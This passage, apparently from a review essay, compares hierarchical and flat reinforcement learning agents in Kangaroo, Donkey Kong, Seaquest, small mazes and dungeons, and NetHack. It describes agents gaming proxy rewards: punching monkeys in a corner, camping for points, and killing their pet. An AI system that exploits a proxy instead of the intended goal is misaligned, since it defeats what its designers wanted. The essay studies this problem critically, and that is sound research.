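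This is not obviously a failure. The Farama Foundation's *Kangaroo* page, which documents the game for researchers, describes the object as scoring as many points as possible while controlling the mother to rescue her baby, as does *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). An agent in the corner scores points but doesn't rescue the baby. The Darmstadt group treats the rescue as the intended objective and the points as a proxy.

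Earlier fixes changed the reward. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) added a reward based on the distance between the mother and the joey, and their agent then completed the level. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast reimplementation of the Atari games, offers a variant of Kangaroo that penalises punching monkeys. Ye and colleagues instead kept the game's reward and changed what the agent experiences early in training.

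### How H2RL trains an agent

H2RL (Hybrid Hierarchical RL) begins by training individual skills, which in Kangaroo cover climbing, dealing with monkeys and dodging coconuts. PPO trained each skill separately, in a modified copy of the game with its own reward. The climbing skill received 20 for reaching certain positions. Its copy of the game had no coconuts, and after losing a life the agent restarted on the last platform it had stood on. The skill for dealing with monkeys received 1 for scoring with a punch and lost 1 for losing a life. Domain experts supplied the number of skills, the rewards and the modifications to the game. The skills stayed fixed after training.

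The controller is a logic program that works from a list of the objects on the screen. In Donkey Kong, where the player climbs past rolling barrels to reach a princess, it has three rules:

- climb if nothing is around;
- use the hammer if there is one on the level;
- jump if a barrel is close.

Each condition has a truth value between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the values of a rule's conditions, so values of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45. When there are several ways to reach the same conclusion, it combines their values with a smooth version of the maximum. People wrote the rules, but training can adjust each rule's weight because these operations are differentiable. The controller picks the skill with the highest value.

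A neural network learns alongside the controller. It sees only the screen and chooses primitive actions directly. A gate mixes the two, so that the probability of taking action a is

π(a) = β_L · π_L(a) + β_N · π_N(a)

where π_L is the policy that results from the rules and skills, π_N is the network's policy, and the weights β_L and β_N add up to 1. The gate has written rules too. In Kangaroo it favours the skills when time is short or nothing is nearby, and the network when something is nearby and there is plenty of time.

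Suppose the kangaroo is at the foot of a ladder with nothing nearby. The gate gives the skills a weight of 0.9, the climbing skill moves up with probability 0.8, and the untrained network moves up with probability 0.1. The combined agent moves up with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. It will often reach the upper floors, while an untrained network alone rarely would.

PPO trains this combined agent on the game reward. Ye and colleagues then remove the rules, the skills and the gate, and continue training the network alone on the same reward. The finished agent is an ordinary flat agent, so any benefit from the hierarchy has to be retained in the network's weights.

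### The learned controller stayed in the corner

To find out which part of the method mattered, Ye and colleagues tested several reduced versions. One replaced the written rules with a neural controller that learned to choose skills. Another used the rules and skills without the network. A third gave PPO the list of objects as well as the screen, to check whether the rules helped only because they used better information. The table shows average scores and how often each agent reached the third floor in Kangaroo.

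| Agent | Kangaroo score | Reached floor 3 | Donkey Kong score | Seaquest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14,592 | 0% | 4,536 | 3,247 |
| PPO with object list | 14,247 | 0% | 4,268 | 1,848 |
| Learned controller over skills | 10,601 | 0% | 418 | 1,906 |
| Written rules over skills | 2,238 | 30% | 905 | 1,281 |
| Combined agent | 5,351 | 60% | 33,657 | 2,812 |
| Network alone, before further training | 2,754 | not reported | 87,780 | 1,802 |
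| Network alone, after further training | 131,842 | not reported | 216,793 | 4,759 |

In Kangaroo, the learned controller ended up in the same corner as PPO. This is close to a direct test of whether skills can make up for a flawed reward when the agent chooses which ones to use, and here the skills did not. The controller presumably had a climbing skill available, but it learned from the game score, and the punching skill earned points sooner. The designers had in effect given it the exploit as a ready-made skill, because they trained the punching skill with rewards for punches that scored.

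The rules led to a different result because they selected climbing regardless of points. Whoever wrote them knew that the joey was at the top and had the kangaroo go up when the way was clear. With the rules alone, the agent still played poorly, always reaching the second floor but reaching the third and fourth in only 30 percent of runs. Adding the network raised those rates to 60 percent for the third floor and 50 percent for the fourth. This is a clear improvement, but it is based on only 30 runs per agent, and the combined agent still earned far fewer points than PPO did in the corner.

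The learned controller might have done better with longer skills, like the one in the simplified soccer task that ran until the shot. In H2RL, the formula for the rule-based policy selects a skill at every time step. If the learned controller also did this, it had to choose climbing repeatedly before it could learn the value of reaching the upper floors. The climbing skill was also trained in a game without coconuts, so it may have failed often in the full game.

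In a version of Kangaroo with continuous joystick actions, the learned controller averaged 19,854 points and PPO only 1,785, so the skills did help with the proxy return. The controller's standard deviation was 18,586, which suggests that some runs found a way to score many points and others didn't. The combined agent averaged 84,665. Ye and colleagues reported no floor success for this version, so the results don't show whether the learned controller climbed or just became better at punching.

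### Is the corner a local optimum?

After further training, the network scored nine times as much in Kangaroo as the agent that stayed in the corner, under the same scoring, so staying there doesn't maximize the game score. Delfosse and colleagues had claimed in 2024 that punching monkeys gives a higher cumulative reward than climbing to the joey. If that were true, the highest-scoring policy in Kangaroo would not be the intended one.

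The combined agent climbed but scored only about a third as much as PPO. Ye and colleagues also pretrained C51, an algorithm that estimates the whole distribution of returns. That agent reached the fourth floor in every run but scored only 8,193. Climbing seems to lower the score until an agent learns how to earn more points along the way or at the top.

But a score of 131,842 doesn't show that the final agent rescued the joey. Ye and colleagues measured floor success for the combined agent but not for the network they extracted from it, either before or after the last stage of training. In that stage the agent learned only from the game score, and nothing required it to use the ladders. It could have replaced the corner exploit with a higher-scoring one. For instance, ringing a bell in Kangaroo makes the fruit reappear, so an agent might go back and forth between the bell and the fruit,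 much as the CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon. In that case the corner would still be a local optimum, but the behavior that maximizes the game score would also be the wrong one.

The best evidence against this comes from DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Ye and colleagues had the rule-based controller play the game, stored its experience and trained a DQN agent on it. That agent reached the fourth floor in every run and scored 114,665. So at least one agent made the full climb and scored far more than agents get in the corner, and I expect the further-trained PPO agent climbed as well. But an agent can reach the fourth floor without reaching the joey, and Ye and colleagues could easily have reported the number of rescues.

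The DQN agent learned from recordings of a controller that reached the top in fewer than a third of its runs, but the agent then reached it every time. Perhaps the hierarchy wasn't needed for this, and any source of experience on the upper floors would have been enough, including a person playing the game. Ye and colleagues stress that their method needs no demonstrations, but they didn't compare it with an agent that had some.

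The scores are harder to generalise from because this version of Kangaroo repeats the first level instead of moving on to later ones. An agent that finishes the level can presumably collect the same rewards again in familiar surroundings, which would make finishing worth more than in the ordinary game. The comparison with PPO is fair because it trained under the same conditions, but staying in the corner might be harder to beat if later levels were more dangerous.

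The other problem is discounting. The agents trained with a discount rate of 0.99, at which a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5 percent of its value, but the reported scores are undiscounted. An agent could score nine times as much by earning points at the same rate for nine times as long, though the extra time would add little to its discounted return. The paper doesn't give episode lengths, so we can't rule this out. Reward clipping, which is common in Atari research, would cause a similar problem. It counts every gain as 1 during training, regardless of how many points it is worth, so an agent trained that way isn't maximising the reported score.

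### Donkey Kong and Seaquest

In Donkey Kong, the combined agent scored 33,657, about seven times as much as PPO. After Ye and colleagues removed the rules, the network scored 87,780, and further training raised this to 216,793. The rules and skills without the network scored only 905. The learned controller scored 418, less than a tenth of PPO's score, so the hierarchy made a learning agent worse even at earning the proxy reward. A plausible reason is that the controller could act only through a few skills trained in altered games, while PPO could use every action.

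These figures are all scores, and Ye and colleagues did not report whether the player reached the princess. Jumping over barrels and smashing them with the hammer both earn points. As in Kangaroo, the game restarts at the first level, so a score of 216,793 could come from many rescues or from many barrels. The standard deviation was 125,655, so the agents probably weren't all playing in the same way. Pretraining also raised C51's score from 3,393 to 183,645, but it only doubled DQN's, from 3,205 to 6,887. In Kangaroo, by contrast, DQN gained far more than C51.

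Seaquest is a submarine game in which the player rescues divers, shoots enemies and has to surface for oxygen. Standard agents tend to shoot until the oxygen runs out. Pretraining didn't help. The combined agent scored 2,812, below PPO's 3,247, and the pretrained versions of DQN and C51 also scored lower than the ordinary ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that their rules or skills for Seaquest may have been poor. If so, the method depends on someone writing good ones, and their quality is hard to check in advance.

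Further training raised the Seaquest score to 4,759, but we can't infer much about the rules from this. Ordinary C51 reached 4,381 with no pretraining, and the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. The final agent may also have trained for longer than PPO. The paper lists 40 million steps as the length of training, and if each stage ran for that long, the network had twice as many steps as PPO, not counting the training of the skills. Extra training probably wouldn't have got PPO out of the corner in Kangaroo, but it could easily account for a modest gain in Seaquest.

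### How much of the gain is knowledge?

In October, researchers from the same group published a related test, *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026). It compared three controllers in a system called NEXUS: a neural network that learned from the game score, a set of written rules, and a mixture in which rules narrowed the choice of skills and a network made the final decision. Each skill learned from its own reward at the same time as the controller, and could also learn from steps on which another skill was active.

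In Kangaroo, progress was measured by the platforms the agent reached. PPO completed 33 percent of the level, and PQN, a relative of DQN that trains on many copies of the game at once, completed 47 percent. The learned controller reached 71 percent, written rules 84 percent and the mixture 86 percent.

A learned controller did help in this experiment, although its result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. It also scored 1,889 points, more than the flat agents PQN (950) and PPO (550). This conflicts with the earlier failure less than it seems to, because PPO's 550 points are far below the 14,592 it earned in the corner in the other study, so the learned controller in NEXUS had little incentive to favor punching. When Emunds and colleagues removed every threat from the game after training, including the monkeys, PPO still completed only 33 percent of the level.

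Emunds and colleagues also tried giving the same knowledge to a flat agent, a comparison that the striker experiment lacked. They trained PQN directly on the skill rewards in three ways: with equal weights, with weights chosen by a language model, and with the written rules deciding which skill's reward applied at each step. All three agents learned some of the individual behaviours but couldn't coordinate them, and they performed much worse than NEXUS. This is evidence for the hierarchy, since separate networks for separate skills made better use of the same knowledge than a single network did.

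But the agents that climbed furthest had no learned skills. NUDGE, an earlier system that applies logical rules directly to primitive actions, achieved 110 percent on the same measure, and BlendRL, which combines such rules with a neural policy, achieved 102 percent. (Figures above 100 presumably include platforms climbed after the first level.) Emunds and colleagues point out that both systems need a great deal of hand-written logic. For Seaquest, NUDGE has 16 rules with 46 conditions, while the NEXUS controller has four rules with four conditions. On this evidence, an agent can climb without learned skills if its rules are detailed enough, and the main advantage of the skills is that people have to write down less of what they know.

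In Seaquest, PPO rescued 6.7 divers on average and scored 915, while the NEXUS agent with written rules rescued 12.4 and scored 2,229. Rescuing more divers doesn't seem to have lowered the agent's total reward, so the fixation on shooting looks like another local optimum, at least at this level of play.

The skill rewards also needed care. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the first versions from the game manuals. Its climbing reward for Kangaroo gave 0.1 for every upward movement with no penalty for moving down, so the agent could have collected it by jumping on the spot. The same mistake sent the bicycle in circles in the 1990s. Emunds and colleagues replaced it with a reward based on the change in height, with a penalty for being below the first floor. They also rewrote other rewards, set the distances at which rules applied and changed the order of some rules. The game's own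 reward did not change, but the agent's behaviour depended on several new ones, and a person had to find the faults in them.

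## Mazes and small dungeons: hierarchy tested against flat learning

In Kangaroo, a controller that learned from the game score could end up in the same corner as the flat agents. Henaff and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Oxford, had more success with a learned controller. They released their algorithm, Scalable Option Learning (SOL), in 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They tested it in a run of 30 billion steps in the game NetHack and on three much smaller tasks, each of which contains a trap for an agent that learns by small improvements.

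### How SOL divides the rewards

Each skill in SOL has its own reward. In a dungeon, one skill might earn reward for increases in the game score and another for increases in the character's health. The controller learns which skills are worth using from the unmodified task reward. The skills and the controller learn at the same time in one neural network, with an extra input that indicates which of them is active.

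The controller also sets how long each skill runs, from 1 to 128 steps in powers of two, so it can heal for 64 steps with a single decision. The skill can't stop early, so longer runs require fewer decisions but leave the agent unable to react if something goes wrong.

This creates a problem for training the skills. Each skill is supposed to maximise its own reward as if it would run for the rest of the episode, but the controller keeps interrupting it. If training counted only the rewards before the interruption, a skill would learn to prefer quick gains. SOL therefore adds an estimate of what the skill would have earned if it had continued. For a skill with n steps left, the value is

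r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(s′)

where the r's are the skill's own rewards, s′ is the state in which it stops, and V(s′) is the network's current estimate of the skill's future return from that state. Suppose a healing skill has two steps left, gains one health point on each, and could expect another 5 points if it went on. With γ at 0.99, its value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 × 5, or about 6.9. Without the last term it would be 1.99. Whatever the next skill does makes no difference, so the healing skill gets neither credit nor blame for the fight that follows.

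### Three traps

The first task is a G-shaped maze. The agent starts close to the goal, but a wall separates them, and the route around it first leads away from the goal. The reward on each step is the reduction in straight-line distance to the goal. If the agent starts 2 units away and the wall stops it at 0.5, moving to the wall and staying there earns 1.5 in total. Reaching the goal earns 2, however long the detour, because the agent regains any reward it lost by moving away. Without discounting, staying at the wall is a local optimum and the intended route is the best policy.

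SOL had five skills here. Four each earned reward for speed in a different one of the four directions, and the fifth used the task reward. SOL reached about 70 percent success over ten training runs, while every other agent stayed at zero. Because the start and goal were fixed, probably about seven of the ten runs learned to reach the goal.

TreasureDash is a hallway with a staircase on one side and gold on the other. The agent has 40 steps. Each piece of gold earns 1 point, and leaving by the stairs earns 20 and ends the episode. The agent can get 20 points by walking straight to the stairs or by gathering gold until time runs out. The best plan is to walk 16 steps towards the gold, collecting 8 pieces, and then take 24 steps back to the stairs, for a total of 28. SOL nearly reached that score. The other agents ended with 20, or with 23 when they picked up three pieces of gold before leaving.

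Of the two ways of earning 20, gathering only gold is harder to leave. An agent that goes straight to the stairs can improve a little by fetching one piece of gold first, which takes four extra steps. An agent that only gathers gold has no such easy improvement, because if it turns back after step 16, it gives up gold and still misses the stairs.

In ZombieHorde, the agent shares a room with more zombies than it can fight at once. It can retreat to a temple that the zombies can't enter, but recovering one health point takes about ten steps, and a full recovery can take more than a hundred. Each kill earns 20 points and healing earns nothing. SOL had one skill for score and one for health. The other agents levelled off at about five kills, while SOL kept improving well beyond that.

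In the two dungeon tasks, the reward is also the measure of success, so they test whether an agent can find the best policy for a given reward more than whether it can cope with a bad one. The G-maze is closer to reward misspecification because distance stands in for reaching the goal. Henaff and colleagues also designed it to be hard for flat agents, after finding that such agents could largely solve the standard mazes with enough training.

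### Separating hierarchy from knowledge

The comparison between SOL and a flat agent does not show whether the benefit came from the hierarchy or from the extra rewards. Henaff and colleagues therefore trained a flat agent on a weighted sum of the task reward and the skill rewards, and a hierarchical agent on the task reward alone. The flat agents used a version of PPO that collects experience in parallel.

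| Agent | G-maze success | TreasureDash points | ZombieHorde kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, task reward | 0% | 20 to 23 | about 5 |
| Flat, task and skill rewards | 0% | 20 to 23 | about 5 |
| Hierarchy, task reward only | 0% | 20 to 23 | about 5 |
| Hierarchy with skill rewards (SOL) | about 70% | close to 28 | clearly more |

Only the agent with both ingredients escaped. The flat agent presumably failed because a fixed sum of rewards can't express when to pursue each reward. In ZombieHorde, the agent should fight when it is healthy and rest when it isn't, but a bonus for health makes fighting less attractive throughout the episode. In the G-maze, equally weighted rewards for moving left and right cancel out. The flat agent received the same knowledge, as a fair comparison requires, but in a form it could hardly use.

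The hierarchical agent without skill rewards was a version of HiPPO, which trains a controller and its skills together on the task reward (Li, Florensa and colleagues, 2019, *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*). In these traps, every skill therefore learns from the same misleading reward. In the G-maze, a skill rewarded for getting closer to the goal learns to approach the wall, and a controller with several such skills has no better option. Multiple Option-Critic, a second algorithm of this type, solved an easier U-shaped maze but failed in the G-maze, even after Henaff and colleagues tried a range of settings.

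Hierarchy trained on task reward alone can sometimes help. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, simulated robots jumped over walls or collected apples while avoiding bombs, and HiPPO beat flat PPO. A snake-like robot scored 5.11 with HiPPO and 2.72 with PPO. A version of PPO that repeated each action for several steps also did worse than HiPPO, so repeating actions didn't explain the gain by itself. But a robot that collects one apple has no particular reason to stop looking for the next, whereas an agent at the wall in the G-maze has to give up reward before it can earn more.

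SOL also did better than the learned controller in Kangaroo, which too had skills with their own rewards. One likely reason is that SOL's controller can commit to a skill for many steps. When Henaff and colleagues fixed how long every skill ran in the two dungeon tasks, performance fell if the length was too short or too long. Letting the controller choose the length worked about as well as the best fixed length. In TreasureDash, the trained controller chose exactly 16 steps for the gold skill, then 32, 64 or 128 for the stairs.

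The hierarchy makes the search easier. With two skills and eight possible lengths, the controller has 16 options for each of its two decisions, which makes 256 pairs. Three of these pairs produce the perfect score, so once the skills work, a controller that picks at random will find one about once in 85 episodes. Having 16 on the list of lengths helped, although the controller could also have made two runs of 8.

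### Skills that nobody specified

SOL's skill rewards rely on knowledge of the task. Someone had to realise that health matters in ZombieHorde, even if nobody told the agent when to heal. To remove the need for this knowledge, Henaff and colleagues combined SOL with DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which learns skills by making them differ from one another. One skill kept the task reward. For the others, a second network predicts from the current state which skill is running, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the correct skill. A skill therefore earns more by going to places where the others don't go.

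In both dungeon tasks, this version learned more slowly than SOL but ended at a similar level, far above the flat agent. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a hierarchy can escape a local optimum without information about what the designers want. The skills only have to take the agent to different places, and the agent can then learn from the unchanged task reward which skills are useful. The researchers still chose the number of skills and the weight of the diversity reward by trying several values. They didn't run this version in the G-maze.

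The results also depended little on the designers' exact choice of skills. Duplicates of useful skills made little difference. Adding two irrelevant skills, such as gold collecting in ZombieHorde, slowed learning, but the agent eventually caught up. All of these sets still contained the skills that the task required. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, warns that a badly matched set can slow learning or exclude the best policy.

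### The discount rate may have deepened the traps

All the agents in these tasks used a discount rate of 0.99, which matters most in the G-maze. Suppose the detour takes the agent from 2 units away to 6 over 100 steps, and then to the goal over another 150. The undiscounted total is still 2, but the discounted return is about −1.4 because the losses come before the gains. Walking to the wall in 30 steps and staying there would return about 1.3. The wall would then be the best policy for a flat agent with this discount rate, and more exploration would not help. The paper doesn't give the length of the real route, so we can't tell whether this happened.

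SOL's controller may have faced a milder version of the problem. The paper's formulas discount every step, but the code in its appendix appears to apply the controller's discount once per decision. If so, 128 steps of healing would be discounted only as much as a single step. In TreasureDash, the best plan would then be worth 27.8 to the controller, compared with 20 for going straight to the stairs. For a flat agent, the same plans are worth 20.9 and 18.6, so the best plan is still worth more, but the incentive to follow it is much weaker.

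This can't be the whole explanation for SOL's success, because the HiPPO version ran in the same framework and still failed. It does make the comparison with flat agents less clean. Training the flat agents again with a discount rate of 0.999 would be a cheap way to find out how much it mattered. (In NetHack, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, found that the controller's discount rate had little effect on a successor to SOL.)

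### Is it all exploration?

Hierarchy might help by leading the agent to better experience, or by making it easier to learn from a given experience. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested these explanations separately in four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, or move a block to a target either with or without a maze. Flat agents made almost no progress. In the best hierarchical agent, a controller picked a nearby position every ten steps and a lower-level policy learned to walk there.

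Nachum and colleagues first varied how long the controller's decisions lasted, separately for training and for collecting experience. Training on stretches of more than one step was important in two tasks, but lengthening them further brought no consistent benefit. Making decisions last longer while collecting experience helped in three tasks, but not enough to explain the gap between the hierarchical and flat agents.

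They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow agent chose ordinary joint movements, but 30 percent of its training data came from the hierarchical agent's experience. If the hierarchy had made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have lagged behind. When it learned from rewards summed over several steps, which a flat agent can easily do, it performed about as well in three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor.

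The final experiment replaced the hierarchical agent with flat ones. In one method, a flat agent trained on the task reward took turns with another that practised walking to random positions. In the other, five flat agents trained on the task reward, and one chosen at random took over every few steps. Each method matched the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from better exploration, although they limited the claim to the tasks and designs they had tested. The flat methods also worked much better when each agent had its own network, so some of the structure of a hierarchy was still useful.

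The method with five agents had no skill rewards. Differences among policies trained on the same reward were enough for the walking robot, but similar differences weren't enough in SOL's tests on the G-maze or the dungeons, perhaps because those traps are deeper. HiPPO's skills also shared one network in SOL's framework, which may have kept them too similar.

Later research complicates this conclusion, because hierarchy also helps in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't explore. In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) report a maze task in which a hierarchical method succeeded 90 percent of the time and a flat one 16 percent. They argue that an agent can barely tell which action is better when the goal is far away, and that the recordings contain more good examples of how to reach nearby points. They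 used policies trained on nearby goals to teach a single flat policy, which matched or beat the hierarchical methods they tested.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state from their own estimate for the next one, so errors build up over a long chain of steps. On several robot tasks, standard methods levelled off well below full success even with a billion recorded steps, while methods that shortened the chain did much better. Some of these used a hierarchy, but others only summed rewards over several steps.

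The most direct recent test involving exploration is *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). Without using the score, its agent, Wayfarer, discovers skills for moving between poorly connected parts of a game. On ten difficult games, learning with these skills raised the median score by a factor of 2.5 after 100 million frames. Another version used the skills only to explore, without learning their values. It was competitive in the games hardest to explore but worse overall. Part of that gap arose because the two versions added randomness differently. When both used the same method, learning the skills' values gave only a slight advantage.

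Hierarchy therefore seems to help in tasks with a trap mainly by improving exploration, and secondarily by making it easier to learn over long delays. Nobody has yet run the shadow test on SOL's tasks. Training a flat agent on SOL's experience in the G-maze would show whether the hierarchy is still needed once the agent has found the way round. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the network kept a high score after its designers removed the skills and rules, which suggests that the hierarchy may not be needed.

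Both mechanisms help an agent earn more of whatever reward it has. In TreasureDash, the designers wanted this, because 28 points is better than 20. But suppose they mainly wanted the agent to leave by the stairs and set gold at 2 points instead of 1. Gathering gold until time runs out would then earn 40 points, while the best plan that ends at the stairs would earn 36. A controller with SOL's two skills would only have to try a long run of the gold skill to discover this. A flat agent that had settled on going straight to the stairs would earn only 20 points but do what the designers wanted.

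## NetHack: game score, real progress and a false Oracle

Henaff and colleagues built TreasureDash and ZombieHorde from parts of NetHack, a computer game first released in 1987, and trained SOL on the full game as well. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon with more than 50 levels, drawn in text characters, and carry it back to the surface. Every game has a new dungeon, and a player whose character dies has to start over. Winning usually takes between 10,000 and 100,000 turns.

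Agents play NetHack through the NetHack Learning Environment, a software interface from 2020. Rewarding an agent for winning would be easy, but Dharna and colleagues point out that wins are too rare for an agent to learn from. Researchers have therefore usually trained agents on the game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches a deeper level.

### Points without progress

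NetHack's score has no upper limit, and weak monsters keep appearing on the first level. Matthews and colleagues explain that an agent can stay there and kill them for points indefinitely, which is known as camping. With unlimited time, camping would earn more points than any win, so an agent that maximised the score would camp rather than try to win.

In games of ordinary length, winning earns far more than camping. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that winning human games averaged 6.98 million points, based on a sample of 20,000. A camper that earned one point a turn would need about seven million turns to match that. The score is still an imperfect guide, because a player can win with as few as 12,200 points and some experts deliberately keep their score low. But an agent good enough to win would normally have little reason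 to camp.

Discounting weakens that incentive. SOL used a discount factor of 0.99 in NetHack, so a point 1,000 steps away counted for about 0.004 percent of a point now. A win therefore has no practical value to an agent on the first level, and what the agent learns depends on which behaviour earns points over the next few hundred steps.

Agents trained on the score don't always camp. In *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), an agent trained this way hurried down the stairs, attracted by the points for new levels and the gold on them, although its character was too inexperienced to be safe there. It also killed its own pet, which most human players keep alive, in 99.4 percent of games. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the agent could score from.

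### The 2021 competition

The NetHack Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021, received 631 submissions. The organisers ranked agents by number of wins and used the median score to break ties. No agent came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking.

This gave the entrants a reason to play cautiously. Every agent had to play a rotating set of characters, and the weaker ones, such as the Tourist and the Healer, lowered the median. Hambro and colleagues sometimes saw agents stay on the top levels on purpose. This protected weak characters from dangerous monsters, but many probably starved, because a character that doesn't explore runs out of food. Some agents ended a game early once they had enough points, to save time.

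Dharna and colleagues say the agents learned to camp. Some may have, but the three best agents overall were hand-written programs with no neural network. If any of those camped, a programmer had noticed that the score rewarded camping.

The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry with a neural network. AutoAscend's programmers wrote strategies for exploring a level, fighting, eating and emergency healing, and rules for when one should interrupt another. RAPH was also a hierarchy in which written rules picked the skill, and its network learned only how to fight. In both programs, as in the most successful Kangaroo controllers, people had decided when to use each skill.

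About 1 in 20 of AutoAscend's games with the Valkyrie, one of the stronger characters, scored over 30,000 points, and a similar share reached the tenth dungeon level. These were usually different games, so a high score didn't reliably indicate a deep descent, even for one program playing one character.

### More points for SOL

SOL trained on NetHack for 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks. The controller learned from the game score and had the same two skills as in ZombieHorde, one for score and one for health. Henaff and colleagues compared SOL with the same three kinds of agent as in the smaller dungeons: a flat agent with the health reward, a flat agent without it, and a hierarchy without skill rewards.

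SOL earned clearly more points than the other three, which all scored about the same, and its score was still rising when training stopped. The result held for three characters. SOL's network was only 3 percent larger than the flat agent's, so its size is unlikely to explain the difference. As in ZombieHorde, adding a health reward to the flat agent didn't help.

The paper gives no figures for the depth the agents reached, so it doesn't show whether SOL also got further in the game. The only evidence is a description of how SOL used its skills. At the lowest experience level, the controller chose the health skill 96 percent of the time. That skill fought monsters only when they attacked, so the agent stayed on the first few levels and gained experience from weak opponents. As the agent grew stronger, the controller chose the score skill more often, and the agent fought more and went deeper.

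Henaff and colleagues compare this with good human play, in which a player descends only when strong enough. The comparison is fair, but an agent that simply stays near the top would begin the same way. A higher score could come from deeper exploration, longer survival near the top, or both. Counting the levels each agent reached would have shown which.

### A reward for new territory

Matthews and colleagues, several of whom had worked on SOL, changed the task reward from the game score to scout, which an agent earns by revealing parts of the map it hasn't seen. They were following the advice of *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (2026), an earlier blog post that some of them had worked on.

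An agent that camps on the first level stops earning scout reward once it has seen the whole level. Killing more monsters there earns nothing, so it has to go somewhere new to earn more. Because the dungeon is finite, the total reward is finite too, and an agent that keeps collecting it will eventually reach the last level. Scout is still a proxy, because picking up the amulet earns nothing in itself, and neither does carrying it back through levels the agent has already explored.

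The algorithm also changed. In Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces (HBS), the controller doesn't pick one skill from a list. It sets a weight for each of several rewards, and a single lower-level policy then tries to maximise

ρ₁R₁ + ρ₂R₂ + … + ρₙRₙ

for the next 1 to 128 steps, where the R's are the rewards and the ρ's the weights. There were five rewards in NetHack: scout, going back up a level, getting better armour, eating, and gaining experience, which comes mostly from killing monsters. With three possible settings for each weight, the controller can choose from 3⁵ = 243 mixtures, although some of them amount to the same thing. A hungry character can keep exploring with extra weight on food, whereas SOL would have to switch from an exploring skill to an eating skill.

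The argument for this design uses a 2017 theorem by Ronan Fruit and Alessandro Lazaric. An agent's regret is the reward it gives up, over T steps, compared with the best possible policy. For an agent that chooses among fixed skills,

regret = regret within the skills + T × (V* − V*ₛ)

where V* is the value of the best policy and V*ₛ is the value of the best policy that the skills allow. The first term tends to be small because the controller has fewer decisions to learn. The second stays however well the controller learns, and the only way to reduce it is to have better skills. Mixing rewards gives the controller many more behaviours to choose from without anyone having to write more rewards.

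As in the bound for IHOMP, "best" here means best by the task reward, so the theorem would offer no protection if that reward were still the game score.

### Both branches of the dungeon

Matthews and colleagues trained HBS, SOL and two flat PPO agents for 40 billion steps, with five runs of each. One flat agent learned from scout alone, and the other also received some of the extra rewards. HBS learned more slowly at first, overtook the others after about 5 billion steps and finished with the highest scout reward.

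This time the researchers also measured where the agents went. NetHack's dungeon has a branch called the Gnomish Mines, which starts between the second and fourth levels and contains a settlement called Minetown. The main branch leads to the Oracle, a character found between the fifth and ninth levels. Another branch, Sokoban, starts near the Oracle, and the player has to climb a staircase to enter it.

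The flat agent trained on scout alone entered the Mines in fewer than half of its games. Matthews and colleagues think it had learned to always go down, so if it missed the entrance it never went back. With a reward for going up, the flat agent visited the Mines far more often but still rarely reached the Oracle. Individual SOL agents tended to favour one branch or the other. Only HBS often visited both branches, reaching Minetown in one and the Oracle in the other, and it found Sokoban about twice as often as the next best agent.

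These are early parts of the game, yet even HBS reached the Oracle in at most about a third of its games and Sokoban in fewer than a tenth, judging by the scale of the published charts.

In this experiment, a hierarchical agent made more progress than flat agents, but only after people had replaced the flawed game score with scout. All four agents trained on scout, so the comparison shows that HBS makes better use of a good reward. Testing whether a hierarchy can make up for the game score would require training HBS on the score and counting its visits to the same places. Comparing the SOL paper with the HBS paper can't answer this, because the HBS study also gave its agents more actions and used a higher discount rate.

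The experience reward shows how much the change of task reward matters. Killing monsters was one of the main ways to raise the game score, which led to the camping. In HBS, the controller can still choose to kill monsters, but this increases its task reward only if the stronger character later uncovers more of the map.

### Long-term planning or exploration?

A common argument for hierarchy is that it helps an agent plan further ahead. Matthews and colleagues tested this by changing the discount rate. As a rule of thumb, an agent with discount rate γ looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps at 0.99 and 2,000 at 0.9995.

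The flat agent did steadily better the further ahead it looked, up to a discount rate of 0.9995. Above that, its results collapsed, probably because estimates of very distant rewards are too noisy to learn from. The controller's discount rate made little difference to HBS. Even with a rate close to 0.99, HBS did better than the flat agent at 0.9995. These runs lasted 8 billion steps. The two agents' rates are directly comparable because the controller's rate applied to every step of the game.

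Matthews and colleagues conclude that the benefit probably comes from exploration. Consistent with this, HBS generally improved as they increased the number of rewards from two to five, while SOL got worse. The extra rewards gave HBS more kinds of behaviour to try, whereas SOL had to choose among more separate skills, most of which were of little use by themselves.

The evidence is indirect, though. The lower-level policy kept a discount rate of 0.999, so part of the agent still had a horizon of about 1,000 steps. HBS might also do well because it can change its priorities during a game, rather than because it explores better. A flat agent with fixed weights can't change its priorities, and the researchers couldn't feasibly try every combination of weights for it. Nachum and colleagues' shadow test, in which a flat agent learns from a hierarchical agent's experience, would help to separate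 these explanations here too.

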